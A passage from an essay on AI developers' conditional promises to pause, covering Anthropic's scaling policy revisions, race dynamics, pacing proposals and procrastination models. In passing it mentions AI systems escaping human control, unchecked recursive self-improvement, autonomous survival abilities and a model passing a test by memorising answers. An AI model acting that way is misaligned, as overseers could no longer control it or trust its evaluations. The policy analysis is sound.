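In the letter, Bengio says he is not judging those who stay and concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", mainly that insiders have far more information and resources for doing good than the public does. He does not explain how someone should weigh these advantages against the harm.

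Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes the choice that many of his former colleagues think they face. They can stop and be replaced by less conscientious people, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton chose to keep working on the risks from outside. He thinks the public will not find the political will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

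The best argument against a mass resignation is that if everyone who puts safety first leaves, those who remain will be the people least likely to stop at a threshold. In the earlier table, with a 0.7 chance of detecting the danger, a fall in the company's chance of stopping from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the total risk from 5.6 to 7.0 percent. Insiders can also speak with an authority outsiders lack. Nolan points out that Coxon's warning differed from earlier ones because important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed it.

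This argument works only if cautious staff change what their company does, and the evidence for that is mixed. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed in July 2026. The letter shows that insiders can organise. But they asked the US government for tools to slow AI later if needed, which suggests that many of them doubted their employers would slow down unprompted. They were also deferring the decision to slow down.

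Bengio's advice also applies more strongly to some jobs than to others. Someone who makes models more capable adds to the danger directly, and their main defense for staying is that a replacement would do the same work. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities may be one of the few people who would notice if the threshold were crossed. Benton's move shows that a tester can leave and keep testing, though an outside group sees only what companies agree to show it.

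### The facts that divide the two views

Part of the disagreement is about values. Bengio writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", whereas Campos asks for a stated limit and Carlsmith would trade some risk against the benefits of AI. More evidence would not resolve this difference. Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts.

The two sides disagree about how much time is left and how much current work adds to the eventual danger. In the 2023 exchange with the pause advocate, a defender of conditional policies was confident that AI training could grow at least a hundredfold before it threatened the world. The advocate replied that this growth would take only a couple of years. If the defender was right and other researchers would soon have made the same discoveries anyway, work done early in that period did little harm. But if present research brings the dangerous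 system much closer, most of the harm will be done before developers reach the threshold and stop.

They also disagree about whether a test can identify a dangerous model when its developer badly wants the model to pass, and about whether conditional promises lead to binding law or delay it. For employees, it matters whether cautious staff can make their company stop. This last question may be the easiest to investigate, because companies could publish when staff objections delayed a model or halted its training.

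Both views depend on an estimate of what competitors would do. If one company halts today and its competitors continue at the same speed, the halt may gain very little time, and the competitors may be less careful.

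## The case for stopping only together with rivals

Some people would halt AI development at a danger threshold, or even before it, but only if other developers halted too, because otherwise a less careful company would take the lead. They think a stopping point should depend on other developers' actions as well as on models' capabilities.

Part of the argument is that a company needs some market power and a lead over its rivals to afford expensive precautions, such as monitoring models more closely during training or waiting when something looks wrong. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and companies would take more risks. Decker (2026) makes this argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a blog post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He is in no hurry to stop, since he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, but people who are much more frightened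 also accept this reasoning about competition.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) rests on a similar argument. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers could no longer do safety research. The company says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

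The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two lists differ most at the automated AI research threshold, where AI could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of progress. Anthropic recommends that every developer that reaches this threshold make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment testing and published reports. It says it cannot guarantee alone that AI this advanced will be safe.

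### What Anthropic promises about its competitors

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated AI research threshold.

One promise applies only when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which could happen quickly. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on Amodei's proposals, he has written that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor catches up, the delay could end before the safety problem is solved.

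Another promise applies when all competitors at or near this level have strong safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that each of them can make a convincing case that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay until it can. The promise does not apply if even one of these competitors lacks strong safeguards.

The remaining promise applies when a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

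Appendix A would not require Anthropic to wait in a close race where several companies reach the threshold together and at least one cannot show that its model is safe, because Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment in other cases too, but a promise to consider pausing leaves it as free to continue as it would be without one. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

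### Counting only the risk one company adds

In such a race, Anthropic could argue for continuing because its marginal risk is small, meaning that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already create. This argument is sensible in some cases. For example, if three models that anyone can download already help novices make a weapon, withholding a fourth protects hardly anyone.

Anthropic has attached conditions to this argument. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic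 promises to disclose when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, normally approve these reports. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, must also explicitly approve the report. This gives people outside management a chance to refuse, although they would rely heavily on Anthropic's own account of its competitors. The policy guarantees an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information.

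Marginal risk can mislead people even when everyone calculates it correctly. Suppose that three developers are racing and that the chance of catastrophe depends on how many of them continue. The numbers here are invented:

| Developers continuing | Total risk | Risk removed if one more stops |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 10% | 1 percentage point |
| Two | 9% | 2 percentage points |
| One | 7% | 7 percentage points |
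| None | 0% | – |

While all three developers continue, each can truthfully say that it adds only 1 point of risk, because the other two would build much the same thing without it. Those contributions add up to 3 points, but together the developers create 10. If each board considers only its own developer's contribution, the three could approve a large total risk.

The 1-point figure also holds only if neither rival reacts to the halt. If one developer's halt led one rival to stop too, it would remove 3 points, and if it led both to stop, it would remove all 10. A company that uses marginal risk to justify continuing therefore needs to estimate how its competitors would respond to a halt, as well as what they are building now.

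### What the employees asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement with 1,171 signatures, AI company employees warn that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request is that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

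They do not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. They set no capability threshold for a later slowdown, do not say who should order one, and promise nothing about their own work.

Some of the signers could act as well as ask, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His comment is useful evidence of the pressure inside the companies, but a company's leaders could prove him wrong by stopping on their own.

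### Amodei's plan for slowing down together

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

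He committed Anthropic to the embedded evaluators whatever others did, but the remaining steps need other people's agreement. He wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would also be legally difficult and would need government support.

Embedded evaluators are important to any joint halt because few companies would stop on a competitor's word. Amodei wants them to report incidents, check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would see more than outside testers such as Benton can. But as Amodei describes the role, they could report a dangerous training run but not stop it.

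Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years. Accenture's business relationship with Anthropic may make it less neutral as an inspector. Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company from serving as outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, although those reviewers have a different job.

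Leaders of competing companies, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, agreed with the essay within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Trent suspected that slowing frontier development would protect the companies already at the frontier. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, as Parekh notes. The quick agreement weakens the claim that competitors would never discuss slowing down, but agreeing with an essay did not require them to give up anything.

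Leaving authoritarian governments until last is also open to question. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to Amodei's earlier call for democracies to coordinate, argues that governance of such large risks cannot be limited to one coalition. It proposes a United Nations process on verification that draws on experience with arms control.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

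On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law for frontier AI with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing would be an if-then commitment enforced by a government, with capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

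The newest idea is Amodei's speed limit, a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment, though it may still use a new model for safety and security work during those days. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. No particular incident prompted the delay, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models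 to improve safety* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff towards safety and related work and had paused general releases of new frontier models.

These measures may buy little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how far each would push back two milestones:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
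|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimated that the six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, though he thought this figure was slightly too low. All these numbers are medians of wide ranges. He still considered the 14-day wait useful, partly as practice.

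The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if control were lost after six more generations of Claude, six waits of 14 days would delay that loss by 84 days. His main objection was that Anthropic would not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors would do the same. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

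Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that AI can be safe, that its benefits are great and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe differently, but in that passage he gives no test for when that point would be reached.

### Which parts bind anyone today

Almost nothing in these plans has legal force. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary, and its board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. Congress has not enacted Amodei's five principles. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed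 The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The White House was considering turning it into regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Anthropic has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) traces the plan to the company's roadmap of 19 October, in which Anthropic said that rules against deploying dangerous models might also need to cover the speed of research. Under its scaling policy, roadmap goals are public targets and "not hard commitments". Anthropic does meet some of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards almost three months early. Anthropic could publish the pace framework on time too, but publishing it would not by itself slow development.

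California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does bind companies. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

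SB 53 makes it harder for a company to quietly break a published promise, but the company still decides what to promise. The law does not require a framework to include a halt, and a developer that finds its stopping point inconvenient can revise it and explain why. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so California may be unable to enforce the promises in Appendix A unless those documents repeat them.

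### If everyone waits for everyone else

Suppose every frontier developer adopted Appendix A word for word. Two of them reach the automated research threshold in the same month, and neither can show that its model is safe. Neither has a lead, and each has at least one competitor that is not careful. Either could continue without breaking its promise, and so could ten companies in the same position. The promises would require a delay if one company were well ahead, but not in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

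In an autumn 2026 debate about what a careful company should do in that position, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he said his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. If both failed, he wanted to keep open a "plan C", in which the careful companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer before releasing it.

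Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that Alexander's plan amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race. The reasoning behind both is that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good people, and that we must therefore get there first. Alexander's plan does differ if the leader really spends its lead on safety, but competitors cannot see that intention. They see a company accelerating, which gives them a reason to accelerate too.

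Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thought the practical differences were smaller than they first appeared, because Alexander still supported a global pause. He thought the builders must show a very good reason to keep working on something that might kill everyone. Fear of a worse competitor could be such a reason, but only if stopping would actually give that competitor the lead.

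In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a form of lone pause that avoids most of this problem. A company stops frontier training, and possibly smaller-scale capability research. It defines the pause in terms that suit its own teams and moves people to alignment and product work. If other companies don't pause in response, it resumes. The company risks only part of its lead, and its competitors see an actual halt.

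In the three-developer example, suppose that each company would stop if doing so removed at least 1.5 points of risk. At first none does, because each would remove only 1 point. But if one company stops anyway, each of the others would then remove 2 points by stopping, so they stop too. If the companies required 3 points, two would have to stop before the third followed. A company that believed there was no danger would never follow, and only a law could stop it.

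Lifland recommends a similar sequence for countries. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow, so a deal with China is probably necessary.

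People who prefer to wait for their rivals can reasonably reply that a public conditional offer may be how a joint halt begins. A company can say "We will stop training if you do" without giving up any of its lead, and its competitors then know that they would not be stopping alone. The offer also gives employees and governments something specific to press for. Schulman signed the July statement partly because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Amodei adds that companies copy each other's safety practices when job candidates say they chose an employer because of those practices.

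Irving doubts that conditional pauses are easier to obtain than unilateral ones. A conditional pause requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, and he says companies tend not to act on that kind of evidence. His own plan requires some of the same judgement, since somebody must decide whether competitors are following, but the company has stopped training while it finds out.

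An offer to halt training if rivals do would be easier to act on if it specified which training would halt, which competitors had to join, who would check and how long the offer stood. Embedded evaluators could do the checking, but Appendix A supplies none of the other terms and contains no direct promise to halt if others do. Legal limits on agreements between competitors may partly explain this. The fear of falling behind is a weaker excuse, because a company that makes such an offer keeps training until the others accept.

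## Why a reasonable person can keep postponing the stop

Even someone with no competitors can pass every stopping point they planned, and each decision to go on can look sensible when they make it. Philosophers have treated this as a puzzle about preferences, and economists as procrastination.

### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) described such a person in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000, in steps too small for him to feel. Each week he may leave the dial alone or advance it by one setting, but he may never turn it back. Each advance earns him $10,000.

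Every week he has the same good reason to advance, because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. But settings that are far apart do feel different, and the high ones hurt so much that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0. If he advances every week, he reaches the last setting after about 19 years, with $10 million and in terrible pain.

He can foresee this, because at the start of each week he may try any settings he likes before the dial returns to its place, so he knows how the high ones feel. He also has the will-power to stop, according to a passage from Quinn quoted in Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* He keeps turning the dial up because he prefers setting 1 and its payment to setting 0, setting 2 and its payment to setting 1, and so on. Yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Preferences that run in a circle like this are *intransitive*, and a person who follows them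 one step at a time can end up with an outcome he would have refused at the start.

Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. If he chooses 300, then on reaching it he will still prefer 301, which feels the same and pays another $10,000, but he should stop anyway. This conflicts with a common view that it is irrational to turn down something you prefer, all things considered. Quinn's advice also offers little to a man who never made a plan. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, proposes judging the man's choices by the plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, so forgetting to make one would be no excuse.

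Some people think there is no puzzle. If all 1,000 steps together do more harm than the money is worth, then the average step does too, so at least one step must be a bad bargain, whether or not the man can feel it. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested detecting this harm by having the man try the settings many times in different orders and describe the pain each time. He might call one setting "moderately painful" on 3.7 percent of trials and the next on 4 percent. The records would show that difference even though he couldn't feel it in any single comparison.

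### Whether he has to keep to the plan

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that the same puzzle arises even without a hidden harm. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. The trade-off is then no worse for the hundredth cigarette than for the first, so standard theory allows a smoker with stable preferences to smoke either every cigarette or none. Yet smoking a few and then quitting seems reasonable, because the risk accumulates. If each step carried a 0.1 percent chance of disaster (an invented figure), 1,000 steps would carry a 63 percent chance, even though no step looks more dangerous than the one before.

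Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from ordinary projects that have no exact point of completion, such as writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon won't stop anyone from finishing a book, but someone who always reads one more will never finish it. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if none of the choices in it is.

The self-torturer has two projects of this kind, making a good amount of money and living a life mostly free of pain. Rationality requires him to manage both acceptably over the whole series. He may therefore stop at any of a range of settings, even though one more step would earn him more money, but he does not have to stop at any particular one.

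Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore reject the demand that the self-torturer keep to a plan. Suppose he planned to stop at 25 and actually stops at 26. He has more money and feels the same, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that a man who abandons his plan to stop at 25 has little reason to think he would keep to any later decision, and should expect to continue to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a rational person can stop a little later, much as people stop browsing the web in time to finish a memo.

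This is a fair account of someone with good judgement, but it gives everyone else little guidance. The man at setting 26 can give the same reason for continuing at 27 that he gave at 25. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that their case fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer himself. If it rests only on the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, it gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Whoever is right about the theory, Quinn's fixed stopping point is the safer policy for a man who doubts his own resolve, because he would lose only a few payments by stopping a few settings early but everything he wanted the money for by continuing to the end.

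### Putting it off until tomorrow

Unlike the self-torturer, whose reasons are sound at every step, a procrastinator makes a small mistake each time, and the mistakes accumulate. The economist George Akerlof had a box of clothes to send to his friend Joseph Stiglitz, and every morning for more than eight months he decided to send it the next day. He finally added the clothes to another friend's shipment shortly before he went home himself, according to The New Yorker.

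Akerlof always intended to send the box. In *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), he explained that he kept putting it off because the effort of going to the post office that day was more vivid to him than the effort of going the next. Each day's delay did little harm, but Akerlof showed that repeated small departures from the best choice can add up to a large one. He also applied the idea to drug abuse and inadequate saving.

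Asked in February, almost anyone would choose seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April comes, most people are inclined to put it off. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin call this tendency *present bias* and work out what happens when people do or don't foresee it.

In their main example, a student has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week. The student counts anything that happens after today at half its value:

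| Saturday | Value of today's film | How next Saturday's film looks today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | Deadline |

A student without this bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. A *naive* student, who has the bias but doesn't expect to have it next week, compares the two numbers in each row and puts off the report every Saturday until the deadline forces the student to write it and miss the best of the four films.

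A *sophisticated* student has the same bias but predicts it. On the second Saturday, this student knows that waiting would mean putting the report off again on the third and missing the fourth Saturday's film. That film is worth 13, which the student discounts to 6.5. The second Saturday's film is worth only 5, so the student writes the report that day, one week late.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when the unpleasant part comes first, even a slight bias can severely harm a naive person, who may delay any number of times. It does little harm to a sophisticated person, who knows how long a delay will really last. But foresight can backfire when the pleasant part comes first. If the same students each get a single free ticket, the sophisticated one spends it on the worst film because they expect to give in before the best one arrives.

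### A stop that never comes

The same reasoning works without a deadline. Suppose that stopping some activity costs 100 whenever it happens, but feels like 120 to a person who has to do it today. Each delay adds 10 of harm that nobody can undo. Stopping next time therefore looks like 100 + 10 = 110, which beats 120, so the person waits. When next time comes, the choice is the same:

| Delays so far | Stopping today feels like | Stopping next time looks like | Harm already added |
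|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 110 | 0 |
| 1 | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| 10 | 120 | 110 | 100 |
| 20 | 120 | 110 | 200 |

The harm in the last column is twice the cost of stopping, but it never affects the decision because it has already happened. A person who foresaw the whole string of delays would act differently. One delay would still seem worthwhile, at 110, but two would come to 120, which is no better than stopping today, and more would be worse.

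A naive person can still stop if the delays become more harmful. Once the next delay would do more than 20 of harm, the total harm from waiting looks like more than 120, so stopping looks better. Suppose the first delay does 3 of harm, the second 6, the third 9 and so on. The seventh would do 21, so the person stops after six delays, which have already done 63 of harm.

That assumes the person sees all the harm. If they see only half of it, they keep postponing until the next delay would do more than 40 of actual harm. By then they have delayed 13 times and the harm totals 273, more than four times what it would have been had they seen all of it. If the danger is like that of the cigarettes, with the same small chance of disaster each time, it never visibly rises. Someone with this bias therefore stops postponing only if the danger visibly grows while stopping would still do some good.

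### Commitment devices and the right to change a plan

The usual remedy is a commitment device. O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples include alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs, which keep people's savings out of reach until December. In the worked example, a fine of 11 for each delay would be enough. It would make waiting look like 121, so the person would stop at once and never pay it.

Naive people, who most need a commitment device such as a fine for not stopping, are the least likely to want one. They expect to stop next time, so they see no reason to accept a restriction. The device also has to be out of its owner's control when the time to stop comes. If cancelling the fine is easier than stopping, the person may well cancel it.

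The serious objection is that people may learn something after making a plan that justifies breaking it. In a model by Laibson (2015), the effort a task takes varies randomly from day to day, and the person learns how much it will take on a given day only when that day arrives. Anyone who committed to a date in advance would give up the chance to wait for an easier day.

In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) offers a way to be firm without being stubborn. He distinguishes between whether a person would change a plan if they reconsidered it and whether they should reconsider it at all. The self-torturer knows that if he reconsiders at 300, he will find a good argument for going to 301. Under a strict principle that Holton describes, this already makes the plan to stop at 300 a bad one. Under a weaker principle, the plan is fine as long as he will have no good reason to reconsider. New information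 would be a good reason, but merely reaching 300 would not.

### Telling learning from postponing

The economist Frank Schilbach explained to students at MIT that a person with consistent preferences carries out a plan unless they learn something or their circumstances change. Crawford (2014) adds in *Now or Later?* that news can change what a consistent planner does, but not how they rank plans that already allowed for the news.

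Anyone who wants to move a stopping point can therefore ask whether they would have set it later had they known then what they know now. Suppose the self-torturer reaches 300, where he had planned to stop, and hears of a new drug that dulls the pain. He could not have foreseen the drug, and it may justify going on. But if he goes on because 301 feels the same as 300, he is postponing, because he knew before he started that the two would feel the same, and the same reason will apply at 301.

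Tenenbaum and Raffman would rightly point out that one extra step may do no harm. But the test applies to the reason for taking the step, and if that reason would justify every further step, no one can use it to decide where to stop.

The test works much better with a written record. Akerlof warned that people who have committed to a course of action tend to screen out information against it, and memory can be just as selective. A person can write down at the start what they expect to happen, which discoveries would justify continuing and which would bring the stop forward. Someone with less to gain can then check the reason given for continuing against the record.

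A series of revisions is better evidence than a single one of whether someone is really learning. Someone who is should sometimes be surprised by unwelcome evidence for stopping earlier. If each revision were equally likely to move the stop earlier or later, five in a row would all move it later only about 3 percent of the time. Such a run is only a warning sign, because one piece of good news can justify several revisions, and honest learning can also produce many small postponements and an occasional large move to an earlier stop.

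### One more model

An AI developer can be in the self-torturer's position. Each new model may be only somewhat more capable than the last, it brings in revenue and research results, and stopping there seems to add little safety. But unlike the self-torturer, the developer cannot try out the later stages before deciding how far to go, and much of the harm would fall on people who received none of the benefits. The developer also cannot take back what its rivals have learned.

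If each training run instead carried a separate 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk over 20 runs would be about 9.5 percent, and a developer that waited for the danger to rise visibly would get no warning. Comparing each model only with its predecessor makes the danger even harder to notice. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets every earlier step and expects no further ones. He seems rational each time he turns the dial, even though he ends up in agony. A company whose staff change every few years can resemble him, unless somebody keeps comparing the newest model with the one the company had when it made its promise.

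Present bias adds to the problem because a developer that pauses loses revenue and position at once, while the benefit comes later and may be invisible. In the earlier calculation, present bias would lower the chance of stopping even if the tests detected every danger. The models show how this could happen, but they don't prove that AI developers are procrastinating. Amodei's argument that a pause does more good late than early could persuade someone with no present bias. *Procrastination and Impatience* notes that some economists call a postponement "delay" when it is planned and correctly anticipates later behaviour, and "procrastination" when it comes from mistaken beliefs. A developer that follows Amodei's reasoning is delaying in this sense only if it can say in advance what will end the wait, and is right that it will then act.

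Suppose a company has promised to pause training at a capability threshold and then wants to go on. If it finds that the model passed the test by memorising the answers, that new information may justify continuing. If it says that rivals are close behind, the answer depends on what it expected when it made the promise. Learning that rivals are much closer or more reckless than anyone foresaw would count as new information, but the company already knew that it had rivals. The same standard applies to Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment.

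Developers and their employees can also commit themselves more firmly. A company could give an outside body the power to decide when training resumes, which would be harder to undo than a policy its own board can amend. Employees could save enough to live on without their salaries and give a friend a dated note listing what would make them resign. Anyone who is confident they will stop when the time comes, as a naive procrastinator is, will see little need for these measures.

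## How the written promises to pause have changed

A company can revise its promise to pause before it reaches the threshold that would require the pause. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and the latest, version 3.4, includes a changelog with reasons for most of the revisions. Readers can ask of each revision whether Anthropic had learned something new or had found an old promise too hard to keep.

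### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic divided its safeguards into containment measures, needed before it trained or stored a model of a given level, and deployment measures, needed before anyone used the model. It warned that some of these might require research breakthroughs. Anthropic therefore wrote that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever it could build them faster than it could make them safe. Its announcement also said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

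People later argued about how strongly the words "implies" and "implicitly" committed Anthropic to pausing. Elsewhere in version 1.0, Anthropic made the commitment explicitly: "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" the containment measures.

Anthropic told the British government that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". It wrote in a footnote to version 1.0 that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It also expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two.

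### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic issued version 2.0, which removed one of the triggers for stronger safeguards. Under version 1.0, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could gather resources and survive in the real world without human help. Under version 2.0, a model at this level reached only a "checkpoint", which called for more testing and faster preparation but not for the safeguards.

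According to the changelog, Anthropic had used this threshold as a trigger while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that these abilities did not require ASL-3 protection. The change loosened the policy, but it may have been correct. Anthropic had already noted in 2023 that the tasks measured what a model could do if nobody tried to stop it, which "limits the risk significantly".

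Version 2.0 also introduced a threshold for automated AI research, along with several smaller changes:

| Change in version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests after six months of improvements made since training, up from three | Frequent tests had crowded out thorough ones | Loosened |
| No fixed sixfold margin below the dangerous level | The science of testing could not support a precise figure | Loosened |
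| No promise at ASL-2 to stop people from copying a model by training another on its answers | Models at that level were not yet dangerous enough | Loosened |
| An argument that a model is far from each threshold, in place of tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious | Mixed |
| Written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Decision-makers would have a fuller picture | Tightened |
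| "ASL" refers to safeguards and no longer to models | Safeguards could match specific abilities | Clarified |

The changelog omits what may have been the most important change. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, that the second version broadened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government.

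This loosened the policy a great deal, because one careless rival could now release Anthropic from its promise. The pause had therefore become conditional on competitors 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models that needed the level below. It said the promise would add "unnecessary complexity" because dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split its threshold for AI research in two.

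Anthropic had therefore kept part of its promise by naming some of the abilities that would require safeguards stronger than ASL-3. It had not worked out what those safeguards would be, and in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined". Overall, the change loosened the policy. The old rule was meant to ensure that Anthropic never trained a model without knowing what the next level would require, and Anthropic dropped it less than two months before it first needed ASL-3 safeguards.

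The next revision came even closer to a deadline. On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with ASL-3 safeguards.

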